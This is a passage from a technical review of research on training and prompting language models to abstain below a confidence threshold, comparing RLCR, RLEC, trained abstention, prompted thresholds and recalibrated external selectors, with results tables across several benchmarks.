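He and colleagues compared the two methods using the same training data. For RLCR, an outside rule released an answer if the reported confidence was at least t. The utilities below use payoffs of 1 − t, −t and 0, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is the average amount by which the accuracy of the answers fell below the target, counting zero when it met the target.

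| Measure | RLCR, 4B | RLEC, 4B | RLCR, 30B | RLEC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, all questions pooled | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| Utility, average of eight tests | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Shortfall, all questions pooled | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Shortfall, average of eight tests | 0.156 | 0.114 | 0.092 | 0.083 |

RLCR had the higher utility at 4B and RLEC at 30B, while RLEC had the smaller shortfall at both sizes. The two methods had almost the same accuracy when the models had to answer every question.

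The shortfall at 4B is misleading because the measure counts accuracy as zero when a model gives no answers. A model that meets every target up to 80% and answers nothing at 90% has a shortfall of 0.9 / 10 = 0.090, which is exactly RLCR's pooled figure and its figure on four of the individual tests. The 4B model probably almost never reported a confidence of 0.9 or more, which would make it too cautious at that threshold rather than overconfident.

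RLEC's higher utility at 30B comes almost entirely from HotpotQA, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified. RLCR was slightly ahead on four of the other five tests. On SimpleQA-Verified, RLCR's utility fell from −0.094 at 4B to −0.311 at 30B, where it was about the same as that of a model trained only on correctness. There was only one training run per method and size, so it's unclear whether RLCR gets worse on such questions as models grow or whether this run went badly. At 30B, both methods had negative utility on AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified, so always abstaining would have been better than using either.

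At 30B, RLEC and RLCR had similar risk-coverage curves, which don't depend on whether a threshold is set correctly. RLEC's curve was slightly better when all questions were pooled, and RLCR's was slightly better when each test counted equally. The two methods therefore seem about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differ more in how well a requested threshold matches the right point on the curve.

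### Choosing between the two methods

Both methods let a single model serve every threshold, but RLEC requires the threshold before the model responds. With a confidence report, one response can serve both a cautious user and a less cautious one, and an operator can change the threshold later without running the model again. A report also guarantees consistent decisions across thresholds, since an answer that passes a threshold of 80% also passes one of 60%. With RLEC, the model makes a new decision for each prompt, so it could answer a question at 80% and abstain on it at 60%.

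RLEC offered finer control than RLCR in tests by He and colleagues, who varied the threshold in steps of 0.01 on two years of AIME problems, with 1,024 responses per problem at each step. RLEC's abstention rate rose steadily with the threshold, including between 0.90 and 0.95, beyond the range used in training. At low thresholds, abstaining removed many wrong answers and very few right ones. The RLCR model reported confidence only in multiples of 0.1, although its prompt allowed any number of decimal places, so moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would not change which questions it answered. This limitation applies to the model's written reports, whereas a linear readout like the one Che and colleagues used can take any value.

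RLEC doesn't need an outside rule, which is a modest advantage because the rule only has to compare two numbers. This matters most when a user works with the model directly, without software that could withhold an answer. Where such software exists, a separate rule is easier to inspect, and the model can't override it.

Both methods need accurate confidence on the questions the system will face. If confidence is inflated, both give answers they should withhold, but RLEC provides no number that an operator could use to diagnose the problem. An operator with 1,000 graded questions can run an RLCR model on them once and correct the score threshold for any penalty. With RLEC, the operator has to rerun the questions at each requested threshold, perhaps ten times, to find which one produces the intended behaviour.

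## Stating the threshold in the prompt

RLEC trains a model to follow a threshold in its prompt. A simpler idea is to state the scoring rule in the prompt of a model without such training. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it tells the model how the grader will score errors and abstentions. The rule can take either of the equivalent forms described earlier, a penalty of t / (1 − t) for errors or a credit of t for abstaining.

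Their experiments use the credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. At a threshold of zero, it tells the model never to abstain. Because the prompt states the threshold, the model doesn't have to calculate it. Mistakes are easier to make with the penalty form. Moon points out that the 2025 preprint of the proposal gave a penalty of 2 points for a 75% threshold. The correct penalty is 3, and a penalty of 2 would imply a threshold of 67%.

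An evaluator can ask the same questions under several rules and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises. A model that guesses when told to can also be cautious at other times without losing accuracy. However, users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A good score under a stated rule may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, where it has to judge for itself how much an error matters.

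### Results from four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The abstention rates below follow from the published scores. The last three columns give the average score per question under each stated rule, converted to error penalties.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Abstained, no rule stated | Score at 50% | Score at 75% | Score at 90% |
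|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 1% | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 7% | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 4% | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 33% | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

The scores also put an upper limit on the accuracy of the models' answers. With an error penalty, the average score at threshold t equals coverage × (accuracy − t) / (1 − t). Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50 at a threshold of 90%, so at most 75% of its answers were correct, and fewer if it abstained at all. For the other three models, the maximum is between 77% and 80%. So some of the models' answers must have been far less than 90% likely to be right.

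Claude Opus 4.5 was much more cautious than the other models when the prompt stated no rule. When the prompt told it never to abstain, its share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%, which suggests that about a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been right. Withholding them was reasonable at a 50% threshold, but not under ordinary accuracy grading.

In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two responses inconsistent. With no rule stated, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also cut its correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used its two responses to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

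### Estimating an effective threshold

A negative score doesn't reveal which threshold a model applied. To estimate that, researchers can compare its decisions with its confidence:

1. Ask each question with no option to abstain, and record a recalibrated confidence score C for the answer.
2. Ask the same questions again with the option to abstain, under a range of stated thresholds T.
3. Fit a logistic regression for the probability of abstaining.

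With C and T in percentage points, the regression is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × T − d × C))

The effective threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

C* = (a + b × T) / d

A model that follows instructions has C* = T for every T. The slope d measures how sharply the model switches between abstaining and answering. With a steep slope, the model nearly always answers above C* and nearly always abstains below it. If the slope is shallow, the shift is gradual and C* marks only its middle. Without the recalibration in the first step, C* would be a score threshold rather than a probability of being correct.

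*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applies this method to 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to four-option multiple choice. In one experiment, the prompt contained no threshold, only an instruction to be careful and a false suggestion that some questions might have no correct option.

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Abstained | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
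| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | about 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | about 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | about 38.6% |

Of these three older models, Gemma was the least accurate and the least likely to abstain.

GPT-4o's figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from a regression that also includes the difficulty of the question. The published coefficients for confidence alone put the effective threshold at about 56%. The slope was shallow, so GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at 20 points above its effective threshold. Of the answers it gave, 69% were correct, whereas a sharp cutoff at 77% would have let through only answers at least 77% likely to be right.

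In a second experiment, the models were told to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose but was too cautious throughout. The fitted values imply an effective threshold of about 54% when the prompt stated 0%, 82% when it stated 50%, and 96% when it stated 75%. Above a stated threshold of about 82%, GPT-4o would abstain more than half the time even when it was certain.

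The ratio d / b measures how heavily a model weighs its confidence relative to the stated threshold, and it should be 1. It was 1.80 for GPT-4o and 1.05 for DeepSeek. For Gemma it was 0.66, so a 10-point rise in confidence offset only a 6.6-point rise in the threshold. At 80% confidence, a model should be equally likely to answer and abstain when the stated threshold is 80%. Gemma reached that point at a threshold of about 54%, and DeepSeek at about 76%.

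DeepSeek's apparent accuracy may be misleading, though, because those two figures leave out the regression's term for difficulty. For a question of average difficulty, the coefficients give about 62% for Gemma and 96% for DeepSeek, which means DeepSeek answers too often. DeepSeek's slope was also the shallowest of the three.

Gemma's result also depends on the prompt. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. The weight of 0.66 therefore applies to Gemma under the most effective of these prompts.

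They also tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. They used Gemma's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions to calculate a direction that represents confidence, then pushed the model along that direction while it answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. So Gemma does use something like confidence when deciding whether to answer, even though it doesn't compare that confidence correctly with the threshold in the prompt.

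### Stating the penalty without the threshold

An operator might prefer to state only the penalty for an error and let the model work out the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this with their RiskEval framework. They told each model that it would score 1 point for a correct answer, score 0 for "ABSTAIN" and lose λ points for a wrong answer, and they asked for a numerical confidence. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

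Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%. But the models' stated confidence barely changed, and they kept answering nearly every question.

The prompt may have contributed to this, because it also included an instruction to provide a "best answer", which sounds like a request to answer. But Wang and colleagues tried a second version with an instruction to abstain if the model wasn't confident enough, and it made almost no difference.

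They then applied the rule outside the model, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was below λ / (1 + λ). The scores below are for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 points or more. Each score is divided by 1 + λ so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

| Model | Model's own decisions | Rule applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
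| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside rule reduced the losses of all ten models, including the five not shown, but no model's loss reached zero. Many of Qwen3-Next's wrong answers passed even a strict threshold because its stated confidence averaged 94%, with a calibration error of 0.82. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, largely because its stated confidence averaged only 51% and the rule withheld most of its answers.

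There was less to gain on easier questions. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond only from 0.366 to 0.386.

### Rewarding abstention or penalising errors

A model that maximised its score would respond in the same way to a reward for abstaining as to a penalty for errors, if both implied the same threshold.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for a confidence score, announces the payoffs and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The announced payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect of anything in the prompt. In Moon's reading of the results, selective answering responded far more to this reward than to the error penalty, and offering a reward at all may matter more than its size.

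Zong and colleagues also checked whether the models abstained on the right questions. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess. When an error lost 1 point and an abstention lost 0.4, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions from PopQA, a test of often obscure facts. Counting these guesses, it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and given 81% of its right ones, so its abstentions were well targeted.

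GPT-5 mini still abstained too rarely for the announced scoring, which implies a threshold of 70%. Only 64.5% of its answers were correct, so they averaged 0.29 points each, less than the 0.4 points for abstaining. Over all questions it averaged about 0.34 points, and it would have scored 0.40 by never answering.

A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain affected models very differently. It reduced coverage to 29% for GPT-5 mini, 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

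### Naming the option to abstain

Those results suggest that models may respond more to the mention of abstention than to the numbers. Moon separated the two by independently varying the stated threshold and whether the prompt included the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The main test used 500 trivia questions and the same 12 versions of four small open models as Moon's calibration tests. Moon also tested eight other open models, including Phi-4.

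| Model | Extra line | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12 versions | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | No | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | Yes | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Phi-4 14B | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 14B | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention.

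Four of the other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, so they had room to abstain more, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points between thresholds of 50% and 90%. A lack of room, as in the model that already abstained on 93% of questions, therefore can't fully explain why stricter thresholds raised abstention so little.

The extra line both names a way to abstain and limits the form of the reply. Moon couldn't fully separate these effects, but results with other wordings suggest that naming a way to abstain matters more. At a threshold of 75%, asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%. A line that permitted "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55% abstention. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, a larger difference than any produced by changing the threshold.

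### Decisions that no fixed confidence can explain

A model that follows the stated threshold and declines a question at 50% must also decline it at 90%, provided that its confidence in the answer stays the same. Moon tested five thresholds from 50% to 99% and looked for cases where a model declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions did this on an average of 13.5% of questions. The released OLMo 3 did it on 40.1%.

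Moon always took the model's most probable next word, so random sampling didn't cause these reversals. The test can't rule out that stating a different threshold changes the model's confidence itself. But an operator who raises the threshold to get fewer risky answers would still receive some answers that the model had withheld at the lower threshold.

With the extra line, reversals fell to 2.0% on average. This drop isn't evidence of compliance with the thresholds, because a model that abstains on nearly everything has few chances to reverse itself. It could still be applying every threshold correctly if it estimates that nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right. For most of the versions, that estimate would be much too low.

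### Supplying the probability

A model can't be expected to apply a threshold well without an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon removed this difficulty by supplying the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. The stated probability took seven values from 20% to 95%.

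For probabilities between 60% and 85%, a model that follows the rule answers when the threshold is 50% and abstains when it is 90%. Moon measured how much the chance of answering fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, then subtracted the change at probabilities where the rule requires the same decision at both thresholds. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule perfectly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

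This measure is harsh on models that respond gradually, so Moon also estimated effective thresholds:

| Released model | Rule states 50% | Rule states 75% | Rule states 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 11% | 7% | 5% |

OLMo 3 came closest, but its effective threshold rose by only 13 points when the stated one rose by 40. Under a 90% rule, it would still answer about half the time when the answer was labelled 70% likely to be correct, although such an answer loses 2 points on average. Tulu 3's estimated thresholds are below the lowest probability tested, so their exact values mean little, but they fall as the rule gets stricter. The fourth model, OLMo 2, hardly reacted to the supplied probability, so an effective threshold for it would be meaningless.

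The test isolates the use of the threshold better for OLMo 3 than for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, while the other two gave about as much weight to their own P(True) for the answer. Part of their failure may therefore come from not relying fully on the supplied probability.

Reducing the prompt to an abstract quiz with a stated probability, without the question and answer, raised the average response from 0.037 to 0.182. The Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. These models can apparently do some of the comparison, but mostly fail to do it when the prompt includes a real answer of their own.

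### Why a high abstention rate is weak evidence

In the earlier example where the chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best policy at a 75% threshold abstains on 75% of the questions and earns 0.125 points per question. A model that abstains on a random 75% has the same abstention rate but loses 0.25 points per question, because only half of its answers are right.

Something similar happened when Moon gave OLMo 3 a set of 200 harder questions from SimpleQA Verified. At a stated threshold of 75%, the model abstained on 88% of them, but all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

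A model can get a positive score without adjusting to the stated threshold. With the extra line, the 12 versions answered between 7% and 9% of the trivia questions at every threshold, and between 81% and 84% of those answers were correct. They therefore beat always abstaining at thresholds of 50% and 75%, but not at 90%. Someone who tested only at 75% might wrongly conclude that the models were following the rule.

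The measured abstention rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. Some replies contain neither a real answer nor an explicit abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, treated these as abstentions, while a simpler rule looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence. On the same replies from one experimental reasoning model, the grader gave an abstention rate of 20% and the rule gave 1%.

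### Three causes of failure

A model can fail to follow a stated threshold for three reasons, and each calls for a different test and a different remedy.

| Cause | How to test for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't treat abstaining as an available reply | Add a line naming the reply and see whether abstention rises | Better wording |
| The model doesn't apply the threshold | Vary the threshold, look for reversals, and supply the probability | Training, or a rule outside the model |
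| The model's probability is wrong | Grade its answers and plot a calibration curve | Recalibration, or a more informative score |

Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained under GPT-4o's prompt, but new wording fixed this, so its failure belongs in the first row. OLMo 3's results with supplied probabilities point to the second row. The third problem can be large. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, DeepSeek's token probabilities needed a temperature of 29.3 to match its accuracy. On a question with two options, that would reduce a probability of 99% to about 54%. A model that applied a 75% threshold perfectly to the uncorrected probabilities would still answer far too often.

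Two of the larger models that Moon tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded fairly well to supplied probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the extra line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. To apply a threshold to its own answers, a model must also estimate a probability and use it.

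The causes also determine whether overstating the penalty can compensate for overconfidence. Changing the stated penalty could work for GPT-4o, but that model is already too cautious, so it would need a lower penalty. Changing the penalty would do almost nothing for the models in RiskEval.

### What current leaderboard scores reveal

The models in these experiments are older than Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, where the threshold is 50%, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 63%. Neither rate is enough to determine the model's effective threshold. Gemini 4 Carbon could have a cutoff well above 50%, or a cutoff near 50% and few questions on which it is only moderately sure. Claude Fable 5.1 could be answering many questions on which its chance of being right is below 50%, or mostly questions on which that chance is above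 50%.

Asking the same questions without allowing abstention would help distinguish these cases. Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer about 37% of the questions. If 30% of its forced answers to those questions were right, abstaining would have raised its net score by about 15 points. If 60% were right, abstaining would have lowered its net score by about 7 points, and its threshold would be too high for this test.

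## Comparing trained abstention with an external threshold, on familiar and new questions

An operator with a few thousand labelled questions can use them to train the model to abstain or to fit an external threshold. A fair comparison tests both systems on the same questions and scores them with the same payoffs. It also needs a baseline that always abstains, because a system can halve its errors and still lose points on average. It should include several training runs with different random seeds and report results separately for each threshold.

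Results from Terven and colleagues show why it matters to run several seeds and report results separately for each threshold. One change to their reinforcement learning raised utility by 0.051 and 0.075 in two runs but lowered it by 0.019 in a third, so a team that stopped after two runs could have reported a success. Coverage for one of their external thresholds averaged 20%, but it was 40% at one threshold and 0.1% at another.

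### Reinforcement learning against an external threshold

Terven and colleagues built all their systems on Qwen3-14B and tested them on 2,000 TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The utilities below give a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, where t is the threshold.

The external systems all scored the same candidate answers, which the unmodified model had generated. One used the raw P(True) score, and another recalibrated that score on 500 labelled answers. A third used a learned selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right. The selector was then recalibrated on the same 500 answers.

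They also trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. The training thresholds were 60%, 75% and 90%, so both test thresholds were new to the models. The versions differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at once, in whether each question appeared at one threshold or all three, and in whether the penalty changed with the threshold in the prompt or stayed at the value for 75%.

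| System | Utility | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Trained: groups of four, one threshold per question | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| Trained: groups of eight, one threshold per question | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% |
| Trained: groups of eight, three thresholds per question | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Trained: same, but with a fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
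| External: raw P(True) | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| External: recalibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| External: learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibrating P(True) raised utility from −0.075 to +0.024, mostly by withholding answers that had been losing points. The selector raised utility by a further 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026) and did better in all three runs. The additional labels don't explain this gain, because P(True)'s utility stayed at 0.024 when Terven and colleagues refit it with the same 8,000 labels. The selector seems to have learned something about the questions and answers that P(True) doesn't capture.

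At a threshold of 65%, recalibrated P(True) had 40% coverage and a selective risk of 23.0%, while the selector had 41% coverage and a selective risk of 16.2%. At 85%, recalibrated P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers, both correct, so it was almost the same as always abstaining, while the selector answered 21% of the questions with a selective risk of 11.3% and a utility of +0.008.

All four trained versions did much better than the untrained model, but only one had positive average utility, and none matched recalibrated P(True). Terven and colleagues formally compared the trained versions only with each other. Larger groups, more thresholds per question and a penalty that followed the prompt each raised average utility slightly, but the 99% interval for each increase included zero.

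The trained models also hardly responded to changes in the requested threshold. On a smaller panel of 200 questions, the coverage of the version trained on three thresholds per question fell only from 30% at a threshold of 60% to 24.5% at 95%, and its utility fell from +0.039 to −0.048. The selector's coverage fell from 46% to 1%, and its utility was positive at all six thresholds tested.

The two approaches differed in training data and time. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and took about two hours, while the selector used 2,000 questions and took under 40 minutes per run, plus time to prepare the candidate answers. The results reflect what was practical on one machine, and a longer training run might have done better.

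### Fine-tuning a model to follow stated thresholds

Moon trained the decision with supervised fine-tuning instead, starting from the released OLMo 3 7B and its answers to 2,540 labelled TriviaQA questions. For the external threshold, Moon recalibrated P(True) on these labels and gave an answer when the recalibrated score exceeded t.

To train the model to abstain, Moon created example replies to 2,276 of the same questions at thresholds of 50% and 90%. Each reply was the model's own answer if recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Other examples taught the model to answer whenever the prompt stated no threshold or ruled out abstaining. The test had 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. Utilities here use an error penalty, so at a threshold of 75% they are four times as large as on Terven and colleagues' scale.

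| Threshold in the prompt | Used in fine-tuning | Coverage, fine-tuned model | Utility, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% | +0.173 |
| 50% | Yes | 31% | +0.112 |
| 60% | No | 4% | +0.079 |
| 75% | No | 1% | +0.036 |
| 90% | Yes | 0% | −0.016 |

The fine-tuned model answered more often at a threshold of 50% than at 30%, although a model that followed the threshold would answer most often at 30%. At 75%, its utility averaged +0.004 over three seeds, which was not clearly better than always abstaining. Moon suggests that the two training thresholds were part of the problem. At 90%, only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as the target, so the training data included little between answering about half the questions and answering almost none.

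Moon then trained another copy at thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Its coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It beat always abstaining at 40% and 60%, which were not in its training data, but not at 75%, where it scored −0.001. This copy also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the improvement may not come from the additional thresholds alone.

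The original two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 75%, it raised utility from −0.054 to +0.088. At the 90% threshold, 29% of the training questions had an answer as the target, which may have made the difference between the two thresholds easier to learn. An external threshold on the same model's P(True) scored about +0.10, but its recalibration used labels from the test questions, which favours it. Based on one training run and 500 test questions, the two methods look about equal on this model.

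The external threshold needed fairly few labels. On a closely related score at a threshold of 75%, OLMo 3 got −0.042 when recalibrated with 100 labels, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with all 2,540, compared with −0.887 using raw P(True). Recalibrating with only 100 labels was therefore far better than not recalibrating, but still worse than always abstaining.

Moon also applied external thresholds to the 12 model versions from the prompting experiments, using labels from the test questions. Average coverage was 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With payoffs of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, the utilities were 0.092, 0.012 and 0.001. A perfect selector, which gave every correct answer and withheld every wrong one, would have scored 0.237, 0.119 and 0.047. The external threshold achieved about 39% of the possible gain at 50% but almost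 none at 90%.

Moon compared the few answers the models gave when the prompt offered "I abstain" with an equal number chosen by P(True) and found no clear difference in accuracy. The external threshold's advantage at 50% therefore probably came from answering more questions, rather than from choosing better which ones to answer.

### Models trained for a single penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) provide the strongest evidence for trained abstention. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the ternary reward but trains a separate model for each error penalty. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with RLCR to report its confidence, and released its answers when that confidence reached the threshold.

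| Penalty | Threshold | RLCR with external threshold: correct, wrong | Model trained for the penalty: correct, wrong | Gain from training, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3%, 7.4% | 87.6%, 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9%, 5.8% | 85.8%, 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9%, 5.8% | 81.8%, 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7%, 2.6% | 62.9%, 2.8% | 18.6 |

At the 10-point penalty, the trained model gave many more correct answers and hardly any more wrong ones. It abstained on about a third of the problems. On the problems where it usually abstained, a model trained without a penalty was right 75% of the time, which is below the 91% threshold, so abstaining was reasonable.

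However, Mohamadi and colleagues did not recalibrate the stated confidence. The RLCR model's coverage was 87% at thresholds of both 67% and 83%, then fell to 45% at 91%. This would happen if many answers had a stated confidence of exactly 90%, just below the highest threshold. Under the 10-point penalty, the RLCR model scores about 17 points per 100 questions with a threshold of 91% and about 23 with 83%, based on the published figures, while the trained model scored about 35. A better threshold would have closed at least a third of the gap, though the published results don't show whether any threshold would have closed all of it.

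Mohamadi and colleagues chose each model's training step by its results on the same problems they used for the comparison. Choosing separately for every penalty may slightly favour the specialised models. They also report only one model per penalty, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

High penalties sometimes produced the complete abstention described earlier. A model trained on logic puzzles with a 10-point penalty abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at about step 80, but this rate fell to about 10% by step 300. With a 20-point penalty, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. A model trained on medical questions with a 10-point penalty ended up abstaining on all but about 0.4% of the questions.

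### Why the results differ

Group normalisation can't explain why training looked better in Reinforced Hesitation than in the experiment by Terven and colleagues, because neither used it.

The reward scale is a more plausible reason that the models Terven and colleagues trained hardly responded to the prompt. Their payoffs were 1 − t and −t, the same as RLEC with b fixed at 1, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues used the full penalty. He and colleagues found that models trained with b fixed at 1 behaved almost identically at every threshold. This explanation is an inference, because Terven and colleagues tested no other scale, and He and colleagues used different models and questions.

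Training for one penalty is also easier than training for many. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on penalties from 0 to 10, stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points for separate models each trained for one penalty. It also did slightly worse than a model trained only on the average penalty of 3.6. The single model was trained without reduced rewards or group normalisation, so those can't be the only obstacles.

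However, training with a single penalty was not enough in the experiment by Terven and colleagues. Their fixed-penalty version always trained with the payoffs for a 75% threshold, yet at that threshold it still answered 47.5% of the 200-question panel, with a selective risk of 32.3% and a utility of −0.035.

That leaves the amount of training as a likely factor. Each reinforcement-learning run by Terven and colleagues generated 12,096 responses. The model trained on MATH with a 10-point penalty generated about 225,000, calculated from the published settings, or nearly 19 times as many. RLEC, which did learn to follow many thresholds, trained on about four times as many prompts as the single model trained for many penalties.

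The comparisons also used different external thresholds. Terven and colleagues used a selector trained for the task and recalibrated on labelled answers, while Mohamadi and colleagues used stated confidence without correcting it. None of these experiments compared a model trained at length for one penalty with a recalibrated selector on the same questions. RLEC's mixed results against RLCR don't settle which is better either.

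### When the questions change

A recalibration map stays accurate on new questions only if each score corresponds to the same accuracy as on the questions used to fit the map. Suppose answers scored 0.90 are 80% correct on familiar questions and 60% correct on harder ones. With a 75% threshold and a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, a map fitted to the familiar questions releases the harder answers and loses an average of 0.6 points on each. A map fitted to the harder questions withholds the familiar answers and misses an average gain of 0.2 points on each. Releasing too many answers can push utility below zero, but withholding too many can't.

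Terven and colleagues tested this by running their systems on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, without further training or recalibration. These questions were much harder for the model. When it decided for itself whether to answer, 74% of its answers were wrong, compared with 43% on TriviaQA.

| System | Utility, TriviaQA | Utility, NQ-Open | Coverage, NQ-Open | Selective risk, NQ-Open |
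|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated P(True) | +0.0242 | −0.0308 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | +0.0425 | −0.0120 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Trained on three thresholds per question | +0.0091 | −0.0225 | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Every system scored lower than a policy of always abstaining. The selector ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648, but its threshold was still unsuitable. At 85%, recalibrated P(True) had higher utility than the selector because it released only one answer, which was wrong.

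Some of the selector's loss on NQ-Open may come from grading. After Terven and colleagues corrected the answers that a person had reviewed, the selector's utility was −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to +0.006), so it could be slightly better or slightly worse than always abstaining.

Moon found that how well an external threshold worked on new questions depended on which dataset it was calibrated on. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at 75%, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When it was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the model was merely cautious. It clearly beat the prompt that offered "I abstain" at a threshold of 50%, but showed no clear difference from it at 75%.

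Terven and colleagues trace this problem to *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), which showed that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable on questions from another domain. Kamath and colleagues trained a separate calibrator to predict the model's errors, and it did better when its training data included examples from outside the original domain. This suggests that an operator who expects varied questions should include them among the labelled examples.

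Trained abstention can sometimes carry over to new questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the short medical questions in MedMCQA, then tested it on the much longer patient descriptions in MedQA:

| Penalty | Threshold | Accuracy of answers, MedMCQA | Accuracy of answers, MedQA | Coverage, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 59.3% | 56.6% | 75.6% |
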